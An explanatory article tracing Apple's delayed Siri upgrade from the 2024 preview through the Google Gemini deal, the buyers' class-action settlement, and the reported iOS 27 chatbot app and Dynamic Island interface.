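# Apple's Gemini-based Siri app for iOS 27, from the May 2026 reports to release

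## Siri and the upgrade Apple promised in 2024

In May 2026 Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that Apple would turn Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, into a chatbot that would run partly on Google's Gemini models. It would have its own app and appear in the Dynamic Island, the pill-shaped area at the top of recent iPhone screens. Apple announced the rebuilt Siri as Siri AI on 8 June and released it on 14 September with iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system.

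Apple had promised much of this in June 2024, when it first showed a smarter Siri. It then missed its release dates for more than a year. In May 2026, it agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit by iPhone buyers who said they had paid for features that never came.

Gurman writes Bloomberg's Power On newsletter and gets most of his news about unreleased products from people he does not name. Other sites then repeat it. MacRumors, in *iOS 27*, relayed the May newsletter, which also said the new app would delete old chats automatically and carry a "beta" label despite two years of delays. Such reports are a different kind of evidence from Apple's own statements, and the two do not always agree on the history of Siri's delay.

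Each June, Apple shows its next operating systems to app developers at WWDC, its Worldwide Developers Conference. Developers get the first beta, an unfinished version for testing, that week. The public can try a later beta over the summer, and new betas follow until Apple issues a release candidate, the build it will ship unless somebody finds another serious bug. The finished version comes out in September alongside new iPhones. iOS 27 kept to this pattern. In *Alles neu*, a report for the German site Apfelpage, Schwarzenbach (2026) reported that the beta was already in testing by mid-June and expected the final version in September.

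Smaller updates follow through the winter and spring, each with its own betas, and Apple uses them for features that missed the September release. In 2025 Apple began numbering its systems by year, so iOS 26 came directly after iOS 18, and iOS 18.4 and iOS 26.4 are spring updates one year apart.

### How the older Siri handled a request

Siri came to the iPhone in October 2011, labelled a beta, and for most of its life it worked by matching requests to a limited set of types, such as setting an alarm, calling a contact or giving the weather. Software turned the user's speech into text, identified the type of request, and looked for the details that type needed, such as a time or a name. Siri then ran a command that Apple's engineers had written for that purpose. This design worked well for requests like "Set an alarm for six". A request outside the list got a web search or an apology, and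 even a request on the list could fail if the software did not recognise the wording.

Apple opened Siri to other companies' apps in 2016 through SiriKit, a set of programming tools that at first covered only a few kinds of task, including messages, payments, ride-hailing and internet calls. Its replacement, App Intents, lets developers define their own actions for their apps. Tech Times reported in *WWDC 2026* (2026) that Apple gave formal notice of SiriKit's retirement in June 2026, with two to three years for developers to switch.

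Apple's 2024 preview included the question "When is Mom's flight landing?" The older Siri could identify Mom from the user's contacts. But if the flight number were in an email she sent last week, Siri would also have to find that email, pick out the number and check it against live flight data. The older Siri ran one ready-made command per request, so it had no good way to do all of that and would probably have done a web search instead.

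A chatbot can easily understand the question about the flight. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can handle wording that nobody planned for and reply in ordinary sentences. But it can't look up the flight because it doesn't have access to Mom's email. A good chatbot will ask for the flight number, though others may make up an arrival time.

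An agent is a language model that can use tools. The model receives a list of possible actions, such as searching mail, reading a message or looking up a flight, and picks one. It then uses the result to pick the next action, and repeats this until it can answer. Engineers call this tool calling. For the flight question, the agent might search for recent messages from Mom, read the one with the booking, send the flight number to a tracking service and report the time. The method's main appeal is that engineers don't have to write out that sequence beforehand.

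The drawback is that errors compound. If a task takes four steps and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The assistant can therefore fail at about a third of these tasks even when each component looks fine in testing.

### The June 2024 preview

Apple announced the upgrade at WWDC on 10 June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, its new collection of generative AI features. In its press release, Apple (2024) described three new abilities for Siri.

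Personal context would let Siri draw on the user's messages, emails and other data, as in the flight question. A user could also say "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended" without remembering whether Jamie had mentioned it in a text or an email. Onscreen awareness would let Siri use whatever was on the screen. If a friend texted a new address, the user could ask Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. Siri would also take hundreds of new actions in Apple's and other companies' apps, and carry things from one app to another. If a user asked it to send Malia the photos from Saturday's barbecue, Siri would find and send them.

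The demonstration combined these capabilities. An iPhone user asked about their mother's flight and then about lunch reservation plans, and Siri answered using information from the Mail and Messages apps, as MacRumors later described in *Some Apple Employees Have 'Concerns' About iOS 26.4's Revamped Siri*. According to Apple's release, Siri would also check the flight details against real-time tracking to give an arrival time. In the terms above, this is a small agent working with private data. Axios, in *Meet "Apple Intelligence," the iPhone maker's flavor of AI* (2024), identified app intents, the actions that developers define for their apps, as the groundwork for this.

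Two details of that preview mattered later. The keynote was a taped video, so the audience could not see how often the software got the answer right. The press release was also inconsistent about whether the new abilities were already available. Its main text mostly used the future tense, as in Siri "will be able to" take hundreds of new actions, but a picture caption on the same page read "Siri can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps". The small print at the end gave the timing of some features as "over the course of the next year", but someone who looked only at the pictures might reasonably have thought that the features already existed.

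Apple planned a more modest release for that autumn. Axios, in *AI may have just had its iPhone moment* (2024), listed a writing assistant, generators for images and custom emoji, and a somewhat more capable Siri, with answers drawn from several apps left for the year ahead. Apple also arranged for Siri to pass some questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT, with the user's permission. This gave iPhone owners access to a real chatbot, but it could not use information from their apps to answer questions such as when Mom's flight would land.

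### The missed dates

Apple's internal target was tighter than "the next year". Craig Federighi, the company's head of software, told interviewers in June 2025 that the plan had been to ship by December 2024 or, failing that, in the spring. According to 9to5Mac's summary of Gurman's report in *Bloomberg* (2025), his sources said the internal goal was first autumn 2024, then early 2025, then May, then spring 2026. The two accounts, one from an executive on the record and the other from people who had no permission to talk, broadly agree about the original timetable.

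Apple tried to ship the upgrade in iOS 18.4 in spring 2025. That May, Gurman and Drake Bennett reported in Bloomberg, citing several unnamed executives, that Federighi had tried a beta on his own phone a few weeks before Apple meant to ship the update. To his shock, much of what the company's advertisements promised did not work, including finding a driver's licence number by voice. Tsai (2025) quotes the passage at length in *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI*.

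On 7 March 2025 Apple announced the delay. It promised only to deliver "in the coming year" and pulled its advertisements. At WWDC that June, Federighi addressed the delay only briefly in the keynote, saying that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). People argued over whether "the coming year" meant the next twelve months or the next calendar year until Tom's Guide got confirmation that it meant 2026 (*Apple WWDC Interview*, 2025). Gurman reported that Apple was aiming for iOS 26.4, an update normally due in March. In July Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, spoke of "good progress", but by the autumn Gurman was hearing from Apple software engineers who were concerned about how well the new Siri performed.

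Bloomberg traced the trouble to Apple's decision to split Siri in two. The old code still handled existing jobs, such as setting alarms, while new code handled requests that drew on personal data. People at Apple saw this as a stopgap but thought it was the quickest way to release the features. Employees told Bloomberg that individual features might look good by themselves, but that problems began to appear when engineers merged the code and tested the pieces together. According to 9to5Mac's summary of a later report by Gurman, the hybrid failed about a third of the time.

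Such a split would cause problems because the software has to decide which half handles each request, and some requests need both. For "Wake me two hours before Mom's flight lands," the new half has to find the flight and pass the right time to the old half, which sets the alarm. No published test supports the one-third figure, and Gurman's sources may have counted only the hardest requests. But even a much lower failure rate would be bad in an assistant that reads people's email and acts on it.

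The delay also led Apple to move Siri away from John Giannandrea, its head of AI, after friction over the deadlines. Apple gave the project to Federighi and to Mike Rockwell, who had led the team behind the Vision Pro headset.

### Federighi's and Rockwell's explanations

By the summer of 2025, some critics were calling the 2024 demonstration vaporware, meaning a product that a company advertises but does not have. Federighi denied this in interviews after the WWDC keynote. He told Tom's Guide that Apple had planned "two versions of the ultimate architecture" (Cult of Mac, 2025). He said the first was working around the time of the June 2024 conference, and Apple had high confidence that it could deliver that version. The demonstrations ran on the first version, but a complete product for customers would need the second, according to interviews collected in *Apple's Spin on AI and iPadOS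 Multitasking* (Tsai, 2025).

heise online, in *Apple software boss* (2025), gives the next part of Federighi's account. The team spent months improving version one, adding more app intents and better searches, and it did get better. But it never settled at the quality that customers would expect, and Apple came to see the architecture itself as the limit. So it moved to version two.

Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, one of the interviewers, wrote in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025) that most of his guesses before the interview had concerned the tension between a rich AI experience and Apple's privacy principles. Federighi and Bloomberg both gave engineering explanations instead.

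Rockwell told the story again in June 2026, at a talk for journalists in the week of the Siri AI announcement. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he said that in 2025 his team had built a version "that was sort of incremental on top of the original Siri", with tool calling added, "and we had it working". They did not feel that it delivered the experience they wanted, so they chose their other design, which was more ambitious and needed far more extensive changes. He said they "tore it to the ground" and rebuilt Siri on new models.

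Both executives say Apple built a first version on old foundations and then decided to start again, but they give different reasons. Federighi said in 2025 that the first version was not good enough to release. Rockwell in 2026 made it sound like a choice between a working product and a better one. The reports from inside Apple fit Federighi's account better, since a company with a public promise to keep and a lawsuit over the delay would have a strong reason to release a finished feature. Rockwell's "working" could also describe something unfinished. An assistant that answers correctly two times in three can work well enough for a demonstration without being finished.

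Rockwell's account does have some support. In August 2025 Gurman reported that Federighi had told employees at a staff meeting that the full rebuild would let Apple "deliver a much bigger upgrade than we envisioned". Apple therefore had the larger ambition a year before Rockwell described it to the press. Probably the first version fell short and, once Apple had accepted a long delay, the company had room to attempt more than it had promised. TechRadar, in *'We tore it to the ground'* (2026), thought the decision to rebuild was probably right but was less impressed by the explanation, since a company with Apple's talent and experience might have known from the start what a true AI assistant would require.

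### The class action

Apple used the new Siri to sell phones before the software was ready. When the iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024, the company promoted the new Siri in advertisements and videos, which ran for several months before Apple withdrew them, according to the MacRumors report that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*.

Peter Landsheft, a customer, sued Apple on 19 March 2025, twelve days after it announced the delay. Seven similar cases later joined his in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs accused Apple of false advertising, unfair competition, fraud and breach of contract, among other things. Their central claim was that buyers had paid too much because Apple had advertised features that the phones did not have. In September 2025, Apple asked the court to dismiss the whole case, arguing partly that the plaintiffs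 had not shown that they relied on any misleading statement by Apple.

The two sides began mediation the following month and signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on 5 May 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million in total and denied all wrongdoing. Because the case never went to trial, no court has decided whether the advertisements were misleading. In a line that bears on the vaporware charge, the parties confirmed, through the exchange of evidence, the "existence, development, and marketing" of the features at issue. Lawyers for both sides negotiated that wording, so it proves little about how well the software ran, but the plaintiffs had no obvious reason to concede that the features existed if they had found otherwise.

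The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), it covers US residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, excluding purchases for resale. Five of the plaintiffs objected, arguing that some buyers had much stronger claims than others and that the court should consider dividing them into groups. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the missing Siri features had the same underlying value on all these phones.

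The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it can fall if a great many people claim or rise to as much as $95 if few do. Lawyers' fees and other costs come out of the fund first. Starting from about 37 million eligible phones, the newsletter TidBITS calculated that payments would be $25 if owners filed about 7 million claims and $95 if they filed 1.8 million (reported in Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*).

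In their request for fees in November, the buyers' lawyers told the court that early claims suggested a payment of at least $61.06, the amount their experts think each buyer overpaid. By TidBITS's figures, that corresponds to about 2.8 million claims, or fewer than 8 per cent of the phones. A generous payout helps the lawyers' case for their fees. The estimate is also based on partial data, and a late rush of claims would lower the payment.

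Tsai wrote that the standard amount, $25, "doesn't seem like much consolation" to somebody who bought an $800 phone for features that never shipped. He admitted he could not think of a better remedy. He wrote that a longer return period would not help much, because after several months most people no longer have their old phone to go back to.

As of 7 December 2026, the settlement still needed final approval. The deadline to file a claim, object or opt out is 21 December. The court has moved the final hearing to 24 February 2027 from 29 September 2027, the date set in the July order. If the judge approves the settlement, payments will go out 60 days after it takes effect, though an appeal would delay them.

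## The agreement with Google and the slipping release date

Apple needed a better language model for its second attempt at the new Siri. Most of Apple Intelligence ran on Apple Foundation Models, which an internal team was also using to build an assistant it called LLM Siri. On 30 June 2025 Gurman reported that Apple might give up on this approach and pay another company for a model. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025), Apple had talked to OpenAI and to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, and had asked both to train versions of their models that it could test on its own cloud servers.

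Apple's server model had 150 billion parameters and its iPhone model had 3 billion, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*. The custom Google model that Apple later ordered reportedly had 1.2 trillion, eight times as many as the server model. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A model with more of them can usually hold more knowledge and follow more complicated instructions, but it costs more to run, and a well-trained small model can beat a poorly trained large one.

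Apple was also losing the people who might have closed the gap, including the head of its models team. Gruber (2025), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, found the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps about equally good and put Siri and Apple Intelligence "at least two generations behind". That was one user's impression, but Apple's search for a supplier suggests that its managers had reached a similar view.

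### How Google beat Anthropic and OpenAI

Gurman told the podcast TBPN in January 2026 that Apple was initially "going to rebuild Siri around Claude", according to MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026). But Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling annually for three years. If the first year had cost $2 billion, all three would have cost $14 billion. Google's reported price comes to about $3 billion over the same period.

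Gurman had described the same dispute in June 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was asking for a multibillion-dollar annual fee that rose sharply each year (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2025). His account has been consistent, but it comes from one reporter's sources, and neither company has published the terms they discussed.

By August Apple had approached Google too, and Google had begun training a model that could run on Apple's servers, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple considers Google Gemini to power next-gen Siri, internal AI ‘bake-off’ underway* (2025). At the start of November, Gurman reported in his newsletter that Apple had judged Anthropic's model better than Google's, but that Google's offer made more sense financially, partly because Apple and Google already had a search deal. Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025) quotes part of the passage.

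Gruber disagreed with readers who thought this showed Apple settling for second best. He compared the decision to test-driving a Mercedes and a BMW, liking the Mercedes slightly more, and buying the BMW because the dealer offered a far better price. Both models were far ahead of what Apple had, so a small difference in quality mattered less than a large difference in cost. This seems right for the ordinary questions people ask an assistant. It is harder to judge for long tasks, because small differences in reliability compound over several steps and Apple has not published its test results.

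Gruber found Google's side of the deal more puzzling. Google already pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for searches from Safari, the iPhone's web browser, so Apple would be returning about 5 per cent of that by paying $1 billion a year for Gemini. The fee is also very small compared with the more than $100 billion that Google took in during a single quarter of 2025. Gruber guessed that Google saw a strategic advantage in keeping OpenAI and Anthropic out of the iPhone.

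OpenAI's part in this is less clear. In January 2026 a person close to the company told the Financial Times that it had made "a conscious decision to not become the custom model provider for Apple" the previous autumn. It preferred to focus on its own AI devices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious reason to describe losing a large customer to its main rival as its own decision. iDrop News' *Why Apple Chose Google’s Brain Over OpenAI’s Ambition* pointed out that OpenAI had been willing to talk in June, and that the Financial Times did not specify whether Apple ever made OpenAI an offer.

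### The reported terms and the joint statement

The best-known figures come from Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (5 November 2025), which relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. It reported that Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, and that the two companies were still finalising the agreement.

Gemini would serve as Siri's planner and summariser. For the question about Mom's flight, the planner would work out the steps and the summariser would turn the results into an answer. Apple's own models would still handle some other functions. Everything would run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests, designed so that nobody, including Apple, can keep or read those requests.

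Gurman's sources also said that Apple saw Gemini as temporary. Its models team was working on its own 1-trillion-parameter model and hoped to have it ready for consumer use as early as 2026. The sources expected the two companies to say little in public, with Google as a behind-the-scenes supplier.

On that last point they were wrong. On 12 January 2026 the companies published a joint statement, two paragraphs long, on Google's blog (2026). It is the main public record of what they agreed:

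- The collaboration will last several years.
- Apple will build its next generation of foundation models on Gemini and on Google's cloud technology.
- Apple will use these models in later Apple Intelligence features, among them "a more personalized Siri coming this year".
- Apple Intelligence will continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

The companies did not disclose a price, model size or end date, so the $1 billion and 1.2 trillion parameter figures still rest on Gurman's reporting. The price has some outside support. The Financial Times reported that the deal could be worth several billion dollars over time, which 9to5Mac considered consistent with about $1 billion a year.

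The companies also wrote in the statement that, after "careful evaluation", Apple had determined that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for its models. Gurman's sources had instead said that Anthropic's model did better and that Apple chose Google for financial reasons. Both accounts could be true if "capable" includes running cheaply for hundreds of millions of people, or if Gemini improved between the tests and the announcement. A source told the Financial Times that Google had recently caught up with OpenAI in model performance. But a company is unlikely to announce a new partner by calling it the cheaper option, so the official wording is weak evidence against Gurman's version.

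On Apple's earnings call of 29 January, the analyst Ben Reitzes of Melius asked how Apple had chosen Google and whether Apple might share in revenue from the partnership, as it does with search. Cook repeated the line about the most capable foundation and said "we're not releasing the details of that" (Snell 2026, *This is Tim*). Fortune (2026) called the executives' replies about AI on that call "canned nonanswers".

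One objection to the deal is that Apple now depends on a competitor, since Google makes Android and sells its own phones. Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, argued that relying on Google's technology could give Google leverage over Apple. The objection is weaker if Apple can easily replace Gemini. Gurman reported in January that Apple was designing the new Siri so that it could swap the underlying models, and the in-house project would supply a replacement. But the replacement would have to match Gemini as Gemini improves, and Apple went to Google because it could not match Gemini in 2025.

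### Siri becomes a chatbot

Nine days after the joint statement, Gurman reported that Apple was planning two new versions of Siri for that year. The first would arrive in iOS 26.4 in the spring, keep the existing interface and add the features previewed in 2024. The second, which Apple called Campos internally, would be a chatbot. Apple would show it at WWDC in June and release it in September with iOS 27.

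Gurman's *Apple to revamp Siri as built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* describes a chatbot that would replace Siri's interface on the iPhone, iPad and Mac. People would open it as before, by saying "Siri" or holding down the side button, and could then talk or type. Like ChatGPT, it would search the web, write text, make images and analyse uploaded files. It would also see what was on the screen, find personal files and messages, and control the device's settings and Apple's main apps. Apple had not decided how much the chatbot should remember about its users, and was considering strict limits to protect privacy.

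Gurman gave the figure of 1.2 trillion parameters for the model behind the spring update, known inside Apple as version 10 of the Apple Foundation Models. The chatbot would use version 11, a more powerful custom model that he compared to Gemini 3 but gave no size for. Articles that cite 1.2 trillion parameters for the Siri in iOS 27 are using his number for a different release. Apple and Google were also discussing whether to run the chatbot on Google's servers, which would be a change from the November plan.

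A chatbot was a clear change of direction for Apple, whose executives had argued that people would rather have AI inside the features they already used, such as writing tools and notification summaries. Federighi told Tom's Guide in June 2025 that a chatbot had never been the goal and that people should not have to go "off into some chat experience" to do what they wanted. By Gurman's account, Federighi was in charge of building one seven months later. He had taken fuller control of Apple's AI work in December, when Giannandrea lost his role as AI chief.

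Gurman attributed the change to competition. Samsung, Google and several Chinese phone makers had already built conversational AI into their systems, and ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI had also hired several dozen Apple engineers and was working on devices with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief.

The reversal was smaller in January than it later became. Federighi had complained about sending people somewhere else to chat, and the January plan largely avoided that by building the chatbot into the operating system. Apple was testing a separate Siri app, but Gurman wrote that it did not plan to offer that app to customers. By March, according to MacTrast (2026), he was reporting that Apple did plan to offer a standalone Siri app, which would work much like the ChatGPT and Gemini apps and look something like Messages. Either Apple changed its mind within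 about two months or the January sources did not know the whole plan.

### What went wrong in the February tests

The spring version never came out. Apple had wanted to present it in February and release it with iOS 26.4 in March, and that target still stood in January. On 11 February Gurman reported that testing had turned up new problems and that Apple was now working to spread the features over later updates. Gurman, in *Apple’s latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*, listed several faults:

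- Siri did not always process requests properly, and some of its answers were inaccurate.
- It could take too long to respond, especially to complex requests.
- A bug made it cut people off when they spoke too quickly.
- It sometimes passed requests to ChatGPT that Apple's own system should have been able to handle.

The slowness is unsurprising because an agent may have to call a large model several times in a row to answer something like the question about Mom's flight, and the user waits for every call. If each of four steps takes two seconds, the answer takes eight, which is a long time for a voice assistant to be silent. Gurman gave no timings, but he wrote that versions from late 2025 were so sluggish that people working on them expected a delay of months.

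The ChatGPT fault could do more damage than it might seem. Only Siri can search the user's mail for the answer to the question about Mom's flight, so if it passes the question to ChatGPT, the user won't get the answer.

Apple told its engineers to test the new features in iOS 26.5, which it planned to release in May. Gurman thought that the use of personal data was especially likely to slip. He gave the example of asking Siri to search old text messages for a podcast that a friend had shared and then play it, much like the request about Jamie's podcast in Apple's 2024 press release. The most advanced app commands, such as finding, editing and sending a photo in a single request, were also late. Both features were present in test versions of iOS 26.5 but did not work reliably.

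Gurman wrote that some features might wait for iOS 26.5 and others for iOS 27, but he did not assign each one to an update, and he said the plans could change again. Two additions that Apple had not announced, a web search tool and custom image generation, might still be included in iOS 26.4. The test software also let employees turn on a "preview" of the personal-data features. Gurman took this to mean that Apple was considering warning users that the first release might be incomplete or unreliable.

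These faults were harder to explain than those of 2025, which employees had blamed on the way Siri's old and new code were combined. According to Gurman, the 2026 version used an entirely new architecture, called Linwood inside Apple, as well as Google's technology. The new design and stronger model had evidently not made it dependable. The two rounds of testing are difficult to compare, though, because Gurman's February report gave no failure rate, while the previous year's figure was one-third. iDrop News' *Siri 2.0* suggested the latest problems might be less serious.

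Apple declined to comment to Bloomberg but told CNBC the next day that the new Siri was still on track for 2026. 9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri* noted that this did not contradict Gurman, who had written about an internal deadline. Apple had never announced the March target, so it did not have to admit missing it.

Apple's shares fell 5 per cent that day, their worst fall since the previous April. Many headlines attributed the fall to Siri, but the CNBC article that MacDailyNews (2026) quotes also mentions regulatory scrutiny of Apple's news app. The shares had still been up about 1 per cent on the afternoon Gurman's report appeared, so it is difficult to say how much of the fall was due to Siri.

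The next betas matched his report. The first beta of iOS 26.4 did not have the new Siri, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Beta Launches Without Apple Intelligence Siri Features* (2026), and neither did the first beta of iOS 26.5 in March. The delay also held up a smart home display, whose interface Apple had built around the new Siri. Apple had planned to release the display in March 2026, a year later than first intended, but Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported that the release had moved to later in the year.

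Apple ended up combining its two releases, so the features from 2024 reached customers in September together with the chatbot. This spared Apple from shipping a major Siri upgrade in spring and then redesigning the assistant a few months later, a plan that 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 will have three major new AI features, per report* had said in November seemed odd. But people who had bought an iPhone 16 at launch for the new Siri waited two years for it.

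### What Cook said on 30 April

Before the May reports, Cook last spoke publicly about Siri's timing on Apple's earnings call of 30 April 2026. In his prepared remarks, he said Apple looked forward to bringing "a more personalized Siri to users coming this year", according to Snell's (2026) transcript, *This is Tim (and John and Kevan)*. He did not give a month or an iOS version, or mention the February delay.

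He came closest to a hint when he said Apple couldn't wait to share its work at WWDC, "from AI advancements to exciting new software and developer tools". He did not say that this would include Siri.

Samik Chatterjee of J.P. Morgan asked how Apple was balancing its work with Google against its own models, and whether it needed to invest more. Cook answered that Apple was already investing more and that its research spending had grown considerably over the year. He said the collaboration with Google was "going well" and that Apple was happy with it and with its independent work. Reitzes asked whether the rise of AI agents might lead to a different kind of smartphone, but Cook would not discuss future products.

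He had said almost the same thing about timing in January, when he spoke of "a more personalized Siri coming this year", which was also the wording of the joint statement. The two calls therefore gave investors no sign of a delay. If Gurman's sources were right, though, Apple still hoped in January to release the new Siri in March. By the end of April, the first betas of two updates had appeared without it, and "this year" more likely meant September.

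Cook also gave Google less prominence in April. In January he raised the partnership himself and linked it directly to Siri, telling another analyst to think of the technology behind the personalised version "as a collaboration with Google". In April he left Google out of his opening statement and discussed it when Chatterjee asked.

Cook kept his promise as worded, since Siri AI came out on 14 September, but he had described much less than Apple delivered. "More personalized" fits the 2024 features, and nothing in his remarks suggested a chatbot or a Siri app. On the April call, less than six weeks before Apple announced an app for talking to its AI, he told investors that Apple's approach was "not AI as a standalone feature". Apple rarely describes products before it is ready to show them, so the omission is not evidence that the plan was still unsettled. By the end of July Cook was speaking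 more freely, and Apple's results announcement quoted him as "thrilled to introduce the all-new Siri AI" (Apple, 2026).

On the April call, Cook also discussed his departure as chief executive. John Ternus was to take over on 1 September and oversee the release of the new Siri.

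## The chatbot app and interface that Bloomberg described in May 2026

Cook would not describe the new Siri on the April earnings call, but by then Gurman had published much of its design. On 24 March he reported that Apple was testing a separate Siri app and a new look for the assistant. He added details on 12, 17 and 28 May, and the 28 May article included the first pictures. Bloomberg's news articles relied on unnamed sources, and Apple declined to comment each time.

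In March, Gurman called the Dynamic Island version "one new design in testing" and warned that the final design could change, according to the full reprint in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *Apple plans AI reboot with Siri app, new look* (2026).

By 12 May he was describing it as Apple's plan, in an article mostly about the Camera app. The Star's *Apple plans customisable camera for Pros, Siri design changes in iOS 27* (2026), a shortened reprint, mentions Siri only briefly. The original covered Siri in much more detail, and MacRumors' *iOS 27 Getting Major Siri Redesign With Chat Interface and Dedicated App* (2026) is the fullest summary of it. The Siri details were more accurate than the headline, since iOS 27 came without the customisable Camera app. iDrop News' *Visual Intelligence Finds Its True Home in the iOS 27 Camera App* called this "one pretty big miss" among mostly accurate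 rumours.

### One request, step by step

Users would still call Siri by saying its name or holding down the side button. Since iOS 18 this had made the edges of the screen glow. Apple now planned to put Siri at the top of the screen, in the Dynamic Island. For the question about Mom's flight, the reported design would work like this:

1. The user holds down the side button and asks when the flight lands. A pill-shaped animation appears in the Dynamic Island.
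2. While Siri works on the answer, the pill shows the word "Searching" next to a glowing Siri icon.
3. The pill expands into a translucent panel containing the answer.
4. The user pulls the panel down, and it opens into a conversation that looks like a thread in Messages. The user can now ask a follow-up question, such as whether they are free to meet her at the airport.

The "Searching" label comes from the March article, and Gurman described the other steps in both March and May. In the May version, the conversation could also include small cards showing the weather, notes or upcoming appointments.

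The last step is the biggest change, because most Siri requests had ended with an answer that soon left the screen. A commenter on MacRumors' summary wrote that they had wanted a Siri app for years because results disappeared before they could finish reading and Siri kept no history.

The "Searching" label shows users that Siri heard their question, which matters because Siri had been slow to answer in the February tests.

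### The "Search or Ask" gesture

Apple planned a second way to reach Siri, mainly for people who prefer to type. Swiping down from the top centre of the screen, in any app, would open a bar labelled "Search or Ask" in the Dynamic Island. The bar would also have a microphone button, according to iClarified's *iOS 27 to Bring Massive Siri Redesign, Dynamic Island Integration* (2026). The top edge of the iPhone would then have three different swipes. BGR's *This Is What Apple's Upgraded iOS 27 Siri Might Actually Look Like* pointed out that the left corner opens notifications and the right corner opens Control Centre, the panel of quick settings.

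Gurman described this screen in the most detail on 28 May, in an article available in full as The Star's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri overhaul and AI features previewed in new images* (2026). With the bar open, the user would see eight frequently used apps, recent web searches and shortcuts such as recording a voice memo, plus the weather in the morning or evening. They could open an app, start a text message, add an appointment, search their notes or search the web. The result would appear on a card that dropped out of the Dynamic Island, and swiping down again would continue the conversation in the Siri app.

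The role of "Search or Ask" seems to have changed during the spring. In March, Siri was expected to display the prompt after the user pressed the side button or spoke. According to MacRumors' *Apple Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026), Gurman described it the same way in April and added that it would have a glowing cursor and that the Dynamic Island would have a thin glow around its edges. By May, Bloomberg linked the phrase to the separate swipe instead. Apple may have split voice and typing into two screens after March, or Gurman may have learned more about a design that already had both.

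In March Gurman also wrote that Apple was working to replace Spotlight, the iPhone's existing search, with Siri. A single bar would find things on the phone and answer general questions. Users would not have to choose where to type, but the software would have to tell a search from a question. Someone who types "Mom" probably wants her contact card straight away, while someone who types "When does Mom land?" wants Siri to find the answer. Gurman did not explain how Apple would distinguish the two, or whether ordinary searches would stay as fast.

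Users could also press the bar to send a question to another company's chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. By 28 May Gurman was describing a drop-down menu of outside services, and wrote that Apple had tested connections to Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. One MacRumors reader asked why ChatGPT was still there if Gemini was running Siri. The menu would send a question to a separate chatbot, while Siri itself would answer with Apple's models, which Apple had developed with Google's technology.

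### The Siri app

The app would give people a place to keep their conversations. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* (2026) noted that it had been hard to see how a chatbot would work without an app, since people often have several conversations going at once. The news was a welcome correction to Gurman's January report, which had ruled out a public app.

The March and May articles describe nearly the same main screen. It shows past conversations as a list or as a grid of rounded rectangles, each with a short text preview. Users can search old chats, pin favourites and start a new chat with a plus button. In his 17 May newsletter, Gurman added that users could choose whether the app opened to the grid or to a blank chat, according to iClarified's *Apple to Launch Standalone Siri App With Auto-Deleting Chats in iOS 27* (2026). iDrop News' *Siri May Auto-Delete Your Drama and Push Genmoji in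 iOS 27* suggested that the blank chat might also stop people from reading old conversations over the user's shoulder.

A new chat would begin with suggested questions based on what the user had asked before. A text field labelled "Ask Siri" would appear below them, with a microphone icon for switching to voice and a paperclip for adding photos, PDFs and other files for Siri to analyse.

For general questions, Siri would search the web and reply with a summary, bullet points and large images. It would have special cards for people, places, headlines, weather and sports scores, and it could summarise the day's news from Apple News. Gurman saw this as an attempt to compete with Google's Gemini and with Perplexity, an AI search service. Most of these features were ordinary by then. In March, he had written that voice input and file uploads had "already become standard in modern chatbot interfaces".

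More distinctively, Siri would be able to show results from the user's notes, texts, emails, contacts, calendars and reminders in the same conversation as web results. Gurman said it could write, for example, a note on how to fix a car engine, which any chatbot can do, or an email that included the times when the user was free, which requires Siri to read the calendar correctly. If Siri misses an appointment, the email will still read well, and the user may not notice the mistake until they are double-booked.

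Google announced a competing product, Gemini Intelligence for Android phones, on the day of the 12 May article. Its features included copying a grocery list from a notes app into a food delivery app.

Gurman expected Apple to avoid the word "chatbot" for all this. Federighi had, after all, spoken against the idea in 2025.

### Siri buttons in other apps

In March, Gurman described two buttons that would let people use Siri from within other apps. "Ask Siri" would appear in the menus of Apple's built-in apps and send whatever the user had selected into a new Siri conversation. Someone reading an article could highlight a sentence and ask Siri for more information about it or to find related emails. The ChatGPT iPhone app already had a similar feature.

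Onscreen awareness was supposed to make this possible without a button, since Siri could read the screen. But a screen usually has many things on it, and "What does this mean?" could refer to any of them. Using the button identifies the one the user means.

A "Write with Siri" button at the top of the keyboard would open Writing Tools, Apple's existing features for drafting and editing text, but would add little new. Gurman wrote that Writing Tools could be hard to find despite having been central to Apple's marketing for two years, so the button appears intended to fix that problem.

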